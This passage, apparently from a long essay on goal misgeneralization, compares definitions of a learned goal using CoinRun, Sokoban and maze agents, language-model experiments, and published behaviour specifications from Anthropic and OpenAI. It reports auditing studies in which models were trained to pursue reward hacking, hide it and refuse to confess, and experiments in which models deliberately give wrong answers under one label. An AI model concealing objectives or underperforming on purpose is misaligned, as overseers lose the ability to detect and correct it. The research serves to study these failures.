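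The straight-line distance to the cheese could help decide between these descriptions. An efficient planner's choices would depend only on the number of steps, but the mouse also seemed to respond to how close the cheese looked. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it, but the evidence for this is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%. When they fitted the model to 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, this distance had no weight in three and the opposite effect in one.

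### Plans inside Sokoban agents

More recent work has found plans inside agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents have recurrent networks, which carry some activations over from one step to the next, but no built-in simulator for trying out moves.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions from the activations form a map of arrows that usually leads the boxes to the targets. The map became more accurate when the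 researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the agent follows this map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. At each square on the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associates with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction leading along it. They counted the change as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each type.

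| Layer changed | Agent's own route, probe's pattern | Agent's own route, random pattern | Box's route, probe's pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the plan. The random patterns also succeeded surprisingly often, so the high success rates would have been hard to interpret without that comparison. The boxes still ended up on the targets, so the intervention changed the agent's route but not its goal.

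Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had found a plan inside a similar network, and the plan predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds this plan. They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, in which a high value on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

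They confirmed the labels in two ways. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent switch to an action they had chosen in 88.1% of cases.

The closest thing to a goal in this network is a group of eight channels that mostly mark the targets. They are among the 37 channels whose erasure did little harm, but that doesn't show the targets are unimportant, because the network sees them again in the picture at every step. A more direct test would be to mark a false target in these channels and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

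None of these Sokoban agents had learned a wrong goal. But if a CoinRun agent planned in the same way, researchers could use such a method to see in advance that its path led past the coin.

### A language model with a stated goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a grid as text and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time, so they knew which goal it was supposed to have. They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even in 15-by-15 grids, but recovered the walls less accurately.

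The reconstructed grids help separate goals from skills. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement must be chance, because there are only four possible moves. The real grid also explained the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one did.

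Arghal and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Edits to a single layer at the kind of position where the probes worked had no effect. The probes show that information about the goal is present there, but the researchers leave open whether it causes the model's moves.

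One behavioural result resembles the Keys and Chests result. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but they did not look for this association in the activations.

### Goals that researchers planted

In all these studies, the researchers had to infer what the network had learned. Auditing games avoid this because one team trains a language model to have a hidden objective or habit, which other teams then try to discover.

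In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways the designers don't want, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing the model found the objective. The exercise shows that an audit can succeed, but people who know the answer can't take part again.

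Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours and had an AI agent audit them. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it, then trained all of them not to confess. To check that the planting had worked, they tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and another language model graded the responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

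The auditing agent could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. That tool did not look inside the network.

Tools that examined the network's internals gave mixed results. One was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. One model had been trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent detected this in only 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With the tool that wrote varied openings, it succeeded in 15. On models whose training had explicitly penalized confessions, the tools that examined internals did slightly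 worse on average than chat alone.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to describe activations in words. When researchers gave the language model the difference between another model's activations before and after extra training on risky financial advice, it identified the topic even though the prompt had nothing to do with finance. In AuditBench, a tool of this kind found the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

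Planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes only a small, readable part of what a network represents. Success also depends on how the behaviour was planted. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly concludes that how interpretable such models are depends strongly on how they were trained. In CoinRun, there is also no earlier version of the agent with a different goal to compare it with, because its goal developed along with everything else it learned.

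The researchers know which behaviours they planted, but that doesn't mean they know what form those behaviours took inside the network. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as secretly wanting users to become emotionally attached, sound like goals, while others, such as becoming increasingly peppy during a conversation, sound like habits. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for both kinds by looking at how the models responded, so a model that passed the check for wanting attachment might only have learned to talk as if it wanted it.

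## Definitions of a learned goal that do not rest on behaviour

A language model can talk and act as if it wants a user's attachment without really wanting it only if wanting is more than talking and acting that way. The behavioural objective that Langosco and colleagues attribute to an agent is whatever reward its actions appear to optimize, so it consists of a pattern in behaviour, as insomnia consists of sleeping badly. Researchers who look for goals inside networks treat a goal more like flu, a viral infection that people can have without coughing, since a cough is only evidence of it. On this view a goal is a hidden state that shows itself in behaviour, and the researchers need to say what that state is.

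The CoinRun agent is a useful case for comparing the proposed answers because its behaviour is well known.

### An objective inside a search

Hubinger and colleagues give the strictest definition in their account of mesa-optimizers. A system has a goal if it explicitly represents an objective and uses it to score the options in an internal search. They present having such a goal as a fact about the algorithm a system runs, not about its inputs and outputs, so a planner that never carried out a plan would still have a goal. The definition also explains why a goal might survive a distribution shift, since a network that works out its actions from an objective will keep pursuing that objective in new environments.

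Nobody has shown that the CoinRun network contains a search. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate one and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The network has no memory, so any search would have to fit into a single pass from image to action, and "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" would hardly require one. If there is no search, the agent has no goal by this definition, which requires search. The best-known example of goal misgeneralization may therefore involve no learned goal, intended or unintended. Hubinger and colleagues accept that some systems have no goal in this sense. In their comparison with evolution, plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected and are not trying to achieve anything. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

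It is also unclear what counts as representing an objective explicitly. The Sokoban networks build their plans in a way that resembles search, but whether they contain an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises a similar difficulty about Hubinger's later distinction between a "direct representation" of a goal and a pointer to something in the AI's model of the world. It sets the distinction aside, partly because it is unclear what a direct representation would be, and asks whether human goals are made of direct representations or pointers.

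### What the critic ranks highest

The critic in the CoinRun network estimates future reward, and its estimates look like a ranking of situations. One could define the agent's goal as the situation the critic rates highest. In CoinRun this would be standing at the end wall, yet the actor runs through the wall when it can. The definition would therefore place the goal in the critic, which an engineer could delete after training without changing the agent's behaviour.

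Some agents have no separate actor and take the action with the highest estimated value, so this disagreement cannot arise. But a value estimate counts only the reward still to come. In CoinRun, the correct estimate is 10 when the character is one step from the coin and 0 once it has taken the coin, because the level is then over. Even a perfect critic therefore assigns a higher value to being one step from the coin than to having it. In Keys and Chests, an agent with three keys and three closed chests ahead of it has three rewards to come, while an agent about to open its last chest has one, so the correct estimate is higher at the start of the task than near its end.

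*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning researchers often treat states with high reward as end goals and states with high value as sub-goals. Ranking situations by predicted reward would avoid the problem with value, but the CoinRun network has no output that predicts the reward of a single step.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, suggest a different reading of the critic. In a simplified model with only one decision, they treat actor and critic as two agents with different objectives. The actor's objective is Y, the critic's rating of the action it takes. The critic's objective is

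−(R − Y)²,

where R is the reward that follows. An estimate of 10 at a wall without a coin would cost the critic 100 points. On this reading the critic never valued the wall. It aimed at accurate predictions and made a bad one in a situation that training had not covered.

### A representation that does the job of a goal

A goal could instead be an internal representation that plays the right part in producing actions. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that plans with models it has learned:

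1. It estimates the current state from what it has observed and done so far.
2. It generates many possible sequences of actions.
3. A transition model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to.
4. A reward model scores those states, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. The agent uses the totals to improve its plan.

If PlaNet's reward model has learned to recognize some outcome reliably, that outcome is the agent's goal. If a PlaNet agent trained on CoinRun ran past coins, engineers could compare the reward model's scores for a coin without a wall and a wall without a coin. Those scores would be predictions, like the critic's, but the agent would use them to choose its moves. PlaNet also separates goals from skills. A better transition model makes the agent more capable, but Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is wrong, the agent will plan more competently towards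 the wrong goal.

The CoinRun agent has no separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues extend their definition to representations that implicitly play a similar role, but leave open to what extent existing networks of this kind have such representations.

For such networks, someone has to specify which part counts as the goal. The cheese-tracking channels in the maze network affect the mouse's moves, but a belief about where the cheese is would also affect them. A belief should change when the cheese moves, whereas a goal should stay the same and determine what the mouse does with the new information. Stating that difference requires mentioning actions. A goal is roughly a state that leads the agent to do whatever would bring about a certain outcome if its beliefs were true.

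Functionalists, philosophers who define mental states by what they do, must also specify what role a state has to play to count as a desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies functionalism to language agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions and keep text files of what they have observed and what they want. It argues that these agents have desires in the sense of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom a desire involves a sentence in an internal language. The agents' internal language is English, so anyone can read their desires. Under functionalism, the agents probably count as having desires if the role comes from everyday psychology, but they may not if it comes from the science of the human mind, because they work so differently from humans inside. A file that reads "I want to hold a party" would not express a desire of the agent's if the program never consulted it when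 choosing an action.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that large language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including informational and causal theories. Meeting those conditions does not show that a model is disposed to act, since a system could represent a coin accurately without any tendency to act on that representation.

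Psychologists have a practical test for whether something plays the role of a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes rats that have learned to find water in a maze, after which experimenters move the water. If a rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, the experimenters take this as evidence of a goal, because a goal combines with new knowledge to produce new behaviour. If the rat keeps going there, they take this as evidence of a habit.

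The trained CoinRun agent can't learn that a reward has moved, because its weights no longer change. But one could test whether it uses what it sees in the level. If the only route to the right-hand end began with a detour to the left, an agent that took the detour would be treating the end as a destination, while one that pressed against the nearest obstacle would have only a habit of moving right. Standard levels run from left to right, so the published experiments don't show which the agent would do. The mouse in the corner maze has passed a similar test, since it reaches the corner through unfamiliar mazes where the only route often leads away from the corner first. By this definition, there is stronger evidence of a goal in the mouse than in the CoinRun agent.

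### What training would have changed

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had other effects. They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it lands on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

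0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse lands on its chosen side only a quarter of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will now choose left.

A second experiment separates ends from means, which the scores of MacDermott and colleagues could not do. The experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and its chance of getting cheese. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to the cheese. The definition also excludes things that produce a result by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

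The trained CoinRun policy fails this test too. If coins started to cost points instead of earning them, its moves would stay the same. Kenton and colleagues accept that a trained policy is generally not an agent by their definition. They apply the definition to the policy together with the process that created it, as they do with thermostats. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

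Including the training raises the question of whether it made the coin or the wall the goal. The training record doesn't settle this, because every rewarded episode ended at both. But Kenton and colleagues ask what would have happened under other conditions, and the answer favours the coin. If the designers had moved the coin during training, the rewards would have moved with it and the policy would have changed, as it did when Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in 2% of levels.

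This definition makes the coin the goal only because the programmers rewarded reaching the coin. If they had rewarded reaching the wall instead, training would have produced the same network, but the definition would make the wall the goal, because that training process would have responded differently to a change that nobody made. The definition therefore recovers the reward function, which the programmers already knew, and doesn't help predict what the network will do when the coin is moved.

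The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model omits what a system optimizes but includes the causes of that variable, their method will label those causes as the goal. For example, if a model of CoinRun training included "reaches the end" but neither the coin nor the reward, the method would label reaching the end as the goal.

Another historical approach defines a trait's function as the effect for which selection preserved it. Hearts pump blood and make a sound, but natural selection preserved them because they pump blood. In this definition, learning can take the place of evolution. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that systems are agents if they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Butlin adds that reinforcement learning, unlike learning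 from worked examples, is sensitive to the effects of outputs. He takes this to justify calling the systems it produces agents.

On a selection account, the function of moving right in CoinRun would probably be to get coins, because training reinforced moving right when it led to them. An agent that runs past a relocated coin would then be malfunctioning, like a heart that beats without moving blood, and would not have acquired a wrong goal. Both historical approaches also imply that a network with randomly drawn weights that happened to match the trained network's exactly would have no goal, although it would play every level in the same way.

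### The form of a goal and what it refers to

Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between syntax and meaning from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but mean the same thing. They argue that in reinforcement learning, rewards and values are the syntax of a goal. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences among policies that the whole reward function expresses. Two reward functions can therefore have different forms and express the same goal.

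This matters for anyone who finds something like a reward inside a network. Suppose a CoinRun agent planned with an internal reward of 10 for the coin plus a bonus of

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ is the distance the character has travelled to the right, or zero once the level is over. The agent would receive 1 point for each unit of distance to the right and −1 for each unit back, and would lose the remaining balance at the end of the level. Without discounting, the bonuses in any episode add up to zero, so the best policies are the same as for the coin alone. Researchers who found only the bonus for moving right could easily conclude that the agent had learned the wrong goal. If the final deduction were missing, they would be correct, because running 20 units past a coin would earn more than taking it.

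The meaning of a reward function also depends on which situations the policies face. In the training levels of the simplified CoinRun, the coin touches the wall, so "get the coin" and "reach the wall" rank all policies in the same order and have the same meaning. Their meanings differ if levels with the coin elsewhere also count. Separating form from meaning therefore still requires deciding which levels count.

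Some preferences cannot be expressed as a Markov reward function, the usual form, in which reward depends only on the current step. Abel and Ho discuss a 2021 theorem on this limit. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, always in the same order, and presses a red or a green button in each. The acceptable policies are those that press the same colour twice. Let r₂ be the reward in the second room. For red–red to beat red–green, r₂(red) must be greater than r₂(green), but for green–green to beat green–red, r₂(green) must be greater than r₂(red). No Markov reward function can meet both conditions. An agent could have this preference, and an observer who considered only Markov reward functions would never find it.

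On this account, a goal's content is a ranking of possible behaviours, so even a goal stored inside a network refers to behaviour. The ranking need not match what the agent does, because an agent can prefer a policy it fails to carry out.

A goal's content can also depend on the agent's surroundings. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that an agent's goal need not be completely encoded inside it. One could also conclude, less radically, that the mouse's goal is "something yellow", which happens to lead to cheese where it lives. Nothing inside the mouse determines which description is correct, just as nothing in the red-door mazes determined whether the goal was doors or red things.

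### Goals as an observer's description

A definition based only on a system's internals still requires someone to interpret them. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks whether a machine's internal states, regardless of how the machine came about, can be consistently interpreted as the beliefs of an agent solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the state. Even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation of this general kind, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

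Dennett, whose observation underlies the agents-and-devices calculation, distinguished three stances for predicting a system. From the physical stance, one would predict the CoinRun agent from the electrical states of the chip that runs it. From the design stance, one would use the fact that it is a network trained to turn pictures into moves. From the intentional stance, one would treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will jump over the next monster because it wants to get to the end. On the usual reading, Dennett's general conclusion is that a system has a goal to the extent that the intentional stance predicts it well, and that there is no further question of whether it really has one.

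Rajcic and Søgaard argue from this tradition that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One argument, from granularity, is that adding a condition to the description of a goal always produces a new candidate goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or cheese right now. Another argument, from multiple realizability, is that different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means, so no internal state marks the goal in all of them. They also cite research on mice whose brains encode progress through a task instead of a particular goal. The CoinRun critic's estimates would fit that description, since they followed the stage of the level and not the coin.

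Rajcic and Søgaard support the point about multiple realizability with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks, the probe did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the probe's own limitations could explain the result. The inference is too strong, because the weights determine everything a network does. If the two groups behave differently, the weights contain the difference and the probe failed to extract it. Sorting inputs into two classes is also a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal.

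Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts in pursuit of it. They argue that each of these depends on a prior commitment, and call the set of commitments a reference frame. For the CoinRun agent, two frames might look like this:

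| Property | One frame | Another frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The trained network | The network and its training process |
| Source of action | The network selects each move | Training fixed how the network responds to every picture |
| Goal | The simplest reward function that predicts its moves well | Any reward function that fits, including zero for everything |
| Adaptation | Jumping when a monster appears | Only learning from new results |

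Abel and colleagues argue that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and that an observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness, to dismiss that goal as meaningless. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to future work.

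### What a realist can reply

A realist holds that agents have goals whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them that way. Realists can accept much of the argument about frames. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, since a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. Once the frame is fixed, the speed has a correct value that people can measure. Someone who wants to know what a deployed network will do has good reason to draw the boundary around the trained network, whatever frame would suit a historian of its training. Abel and colleagues suggest that frames could be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power, which would make the choice less arbitrary than they say.

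The objection from multiple realizability rules out a universal goal detector that looks for the same pattern in every network, but it doesn't prevent researchers from finding the state that plays the role of a goal in one particular network. Similarly, people can count money even though it can consist of metal, paper or entries in a database.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. Experiments can separate some descriptions of a goal, as the permeable wall did for "move right" and "stay at the wall", but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. A realist can reply that the goal itself may be vague. If training never separated coins from gold medals, there may be no fact about the network's internals that settles which it pursues. This is still a claim about the network, and editing its activations could provide evidence for or against it.

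The best argument for realism about goals is that successful predictions need an explanation. "It wants to get to the corner" predicts the mouse's routes through mazes built after training ended, so something in the network must produce this regularity. A follower of Dennett can agree but deny that it has to look like a goal, since it might be a large collection of rules about walls and turnings. If a single state produces the routes, changing it should redirect the mouse in every maze, while changing one of many small rules should affect its routes in only some mazes. The researchers' edits to the maze network redirected the mouse often but not reliably, which fits neither prediction.

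Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong internal goals could behave well whenever this served those goals. This shows that observed behaviour can be poor evidence of a system's goals, but it doesn't establish the realist claim that goals are more than behaviour. Such a system would act differently in some untested situation, and a follower of Dennett can include that situation in the description of its behaviour. Realism and Dennett's view could differ only on two systems that would act alike in every possible situation.

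### Defining a goal and detecting one

A definition that is free of behaviour makes no reference to what the agent does or would do. Behaviour may still be evidence for a goal so defined, as a cough is for flu. The candidates differ in this respect:

| A goal is | Does the agent's behaviour appear in the definition? | Result for CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objective in a search | No, it is only evidence | No goal, unless the network contains a search |
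| Whatever the critic ranks highest | No, it is only evidence | Being at the wall |
| A representation with the right role | Yes, in describing the role | Undecided until someone finds such a representation |
| What the policy would have adapted to | Yes, including behaviour under other conditions | The coin, for the training process |
| The effect for which training selected the behaviour | Yes, as past behaviour | The coin |
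| What predicts the agent best from the intentional stance | Yes, and nothing else is needed | Moving right |

The two definitions that leave out behaviour do badly on CoinRun. One may give no answer, and under the other, the goal is something the agent runs straight through. They do badly because people attribute goals mainly to explain and predict actions, and a definition that ignores action can pick out a state that has no effect on what the agent does. The definition by role keeps the connection with action without reducing the goal to a summary of past moves. It allows an agent to have a goal that it has not yet acted on, and it gives researchers something to look for inside the network. It is the most promising definition for studying goal misgeneralization, although nobody has yet stated the role precisely enough to determine the agent's goal in a case like CoinRun.

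Arghal and colleagues note that no established method attributes goals reliably. A definition that does not mention behaviour may still require a behavioural test. To find out whether a network searches over plans, for example, researchers would probably edit the suspected plans and watch whether the moves change. Conversely, the definition by role mentions actions, but once experiments have confirmed which activations play the role in a particular network, researchers can read those activations without letting the agent act. Researchers already use probes in this way to read plans in the Sokoban networks, finding where a box will go before the agent has pushed it.

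## When the intended goal exists only in words

CoinRun's reward function still gives 10 points for reaching the coin after someone moves it, so a program can score any new level. Developers of language models usually have no such function for a new case. Their intentions exist as prompts, instructions to human raters and published documents, and a person or another model has to interpret those words for each answer. This makes the first step of the procedure harder, because the experimenter has to write down both the intended goal and what it implies in the test.

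### Two cases from 2022

Shah and colleagues' experiment with Gopher, in which the model output "What's 6?" before working out "6 + 2", used no reward function and did not change the model's weights. Gopher learned the task only from its prompt. The examples in the prompt all had two unknown variables, but Gopher also handled expressions with one or three correctly, generating a question about each missing value before it answered, so it had learned more than a fixed pattern of two questions.

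The prompt also told the model to give the value of the expression "when the values of all variables are known". Since "6 + 2" has no variables, a model that followed the instruction would have answered at once. Gopher therefore had a description of the intended goal, while the CoinRun agent never had one. But a written goal depends on the reader's common sense in a way that a line of game code does not. The instruction could be read as assuming that there are some variables, for example, though even that reading would give no reason to ask what 6 is.

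Shah and colleagues could not classify InstructGPT's shoplifting advice because they did not know which answers the raters had rewarded. The written goal was also ambiguous, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks how to shoplift. The conflict hardly arose for the untuned GPT-3, which responded to the same question with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. Once tuning had produced a model that answers questions, someone had to decide which of the two aims came first. The advice was a bad answer if the goal was to be "helpful, truthful and harmless", but it may have been a good one under OpenAI's instruction to its raters to put helpfulness first.

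### Identical questions under two labels

A researcher can avoid both difficulties by choosing tasks with one right answer and controlling the relevant training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, did this with multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark. Each question could carry one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions under the two labels were identical. The experiment had three steps:

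1. The researchers wrote responses for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name.
2. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to imitate an equal mixture of the two, using 1,500 transcripts made from 375 questions. Afterwards the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whichever label it saw.
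3. They applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts, all labelled A, and rewarded correct answers. The reward did not depend on the name.

| Accuracy | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After reinforcement learning on label A | 0.63 | 0 |

By the end, the model almost always responded as Alice. When the researchers trained it on label B instead, it responded as Bob and refused the questions labelled A.

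Harder questions or missing knowledge can't explain the model's score of zero, because it could answer the same questions when they carried the other label. Its accuracy under label A was close to the original Gemma model's 65.1%, so it had kept most of its ability. Even a model that didn't know the answers could have guessed among the four options and been right about a quarter of the time, so a model that scores zero must be doing something other than trying to answer correctly.

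Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of training. Suppose a language model behaves like a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight

w_i = e^(η_i) / (e^(η_1) + e^(η_2) + …)

and earns an average reward r_i on the training tasks. The mixture as a whole then earns R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and training that follows the slope of R changes each η at the rate

w_i (r_i − R).

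The η of a policy rises if the policy earns more than the current average and falls if it earns less. With label A, take Alice's reward as 0.6 and Bob's as 0. At equal weights the average is 0.3, so Alice's η rises and Bob's falls at the same rate until almost nothing of Bob is left and the average approaches 0.6. This matches the researchers' preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, where accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60. (In the main experiment, they always took the model's most probable response, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture and probably explains why accuracy did not double there.)

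The calculation does not include what Alice does under label B. Likewise, the part of CoinRun's reward function that covers relocated coins had no effect on training.

The researchers also prove that if several policies tie for the highest reward, training favours whichever had more weight at the start. A third character, Carol, who answers correctly under both labels, would earn the same reward as Alice on questions labelled A. If Carol started with less weight, training on those questions would increase Alice's lead, even though a developer would want Carol. In this simple model, the starting weights determine which of the tied policies training favours, as inductive biases do in CoinRun.

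The actual mixture did not include Carol. The researchers had taught the model policies that each refused under one label or the other, and none that answered under both, so the failure was built in. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select one ready-made policy from several and so ruin performance on tasks outside its training. It doesn't show how often ordinary training leaves a model with such a mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues call the construction artificial and do not expect it to resemble natural failures closely.

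### Refusing is hardly a goal

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model only when the task is non-trivial. Refusing every question labelled B is very easy, much like staying near the top of the map, as the sphere-following agent did. Ruling out a capability failure is therefore not enough to call the refusals a goal failure.

In a variant of the experiment, each character responds to the unfavoured label by giving the option after the correct one, wrapping from the last option to the first, instead of refusing. To do this reliably, the model has to work out the correct answer and then avoid it. Training on one label again reduced accuracy on the other, though not to zero, as one would expect from a model that sometimes gets the answer wrong to begin with. A model that uses its knowledge to miss the right answer fits the description of goal misgeneralization much better than one that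 refuses. But "add one to the correct answer" could also be a simple rule with no goal behind it, like Gopher's habit of asking first.

The basic pattern also appeared in three other language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It appeared too when the researchers replaced the labels with two real question sets. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

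More varied training had corrected the CoinRun agents' behavior, but here it helped only with the labels it included. Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels and built a mixture of 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answers all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E.

They then used years as labels, with policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Training on 2025 questions moved it to the 2025 policy, and then training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 policy. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Developers who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would fix the previous year's failure each time and then encounter a new one, at least for as long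 as the mixture contained a policy that stopped one year later.

This differs from earlier work on models with hidden triggers. According to Barzdukas and colleagues, bad behaviour in those models survived later training because the training prompts never contained the trigger. Here the training itself made behaviour under the other label worse. They also cite 2025 experiments by Jan Betley and others, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks affected a model's behaviour much more broadly. Those results raise the opposite worry, that training will generalize further than intended.

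### Written statements of what developers want

In the experiment with labels, the researchers could declare that every question should get a correct answer. Companies that offer language models to the public have to cover far more situations, and some now publish long descriptions of the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail what the company intends for its Claude models, and the company treats it as the final authority on those intentions. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

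In the scheme that Shah and colleagues use, a document like Anthropic's constitution records part of the designers' wishes. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so it is partly a blueprint. A published version is useful for classifying failures mainly because it has a date. If a rule was public before the model broke it, nobody can suspect the developer of choosing the intended goal after seeing the result.

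Neither company assumes that its models already comply. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and announces tests of how well models follow it.

Unlike CoinRun's code, which determines success or failure on every level, these documents can't always determine whether an answer meets the intended goal. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, although it also ranks priorities and sets some hard constraints. Guo and Wolfe describe the Model Spec as a living document that changes as OpenAI finds "new cases that require specification".

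Suppose a model does something odd in one of these new cases, and the company then adds a rule against it. The rule shows what the company wants from then on, but it is weak evidence that the model departed from an intention the company already had. The same problem applies to the maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line, because its designers could have decided afterwards that either one was the intended goal.

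Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says that some models built for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it, but the introduction does not identify those models or the parts that don't apply to them. This leaves a large gap, because if a specialized model gave help that a general one should refuse, a reader with only the constitution could not tell whether the model had misgeneralized or was behaving as intended. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, raises further questions, including how Anthropic will amend the document and how a model should treat people who claim authority.

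### An attack that the model called harmful

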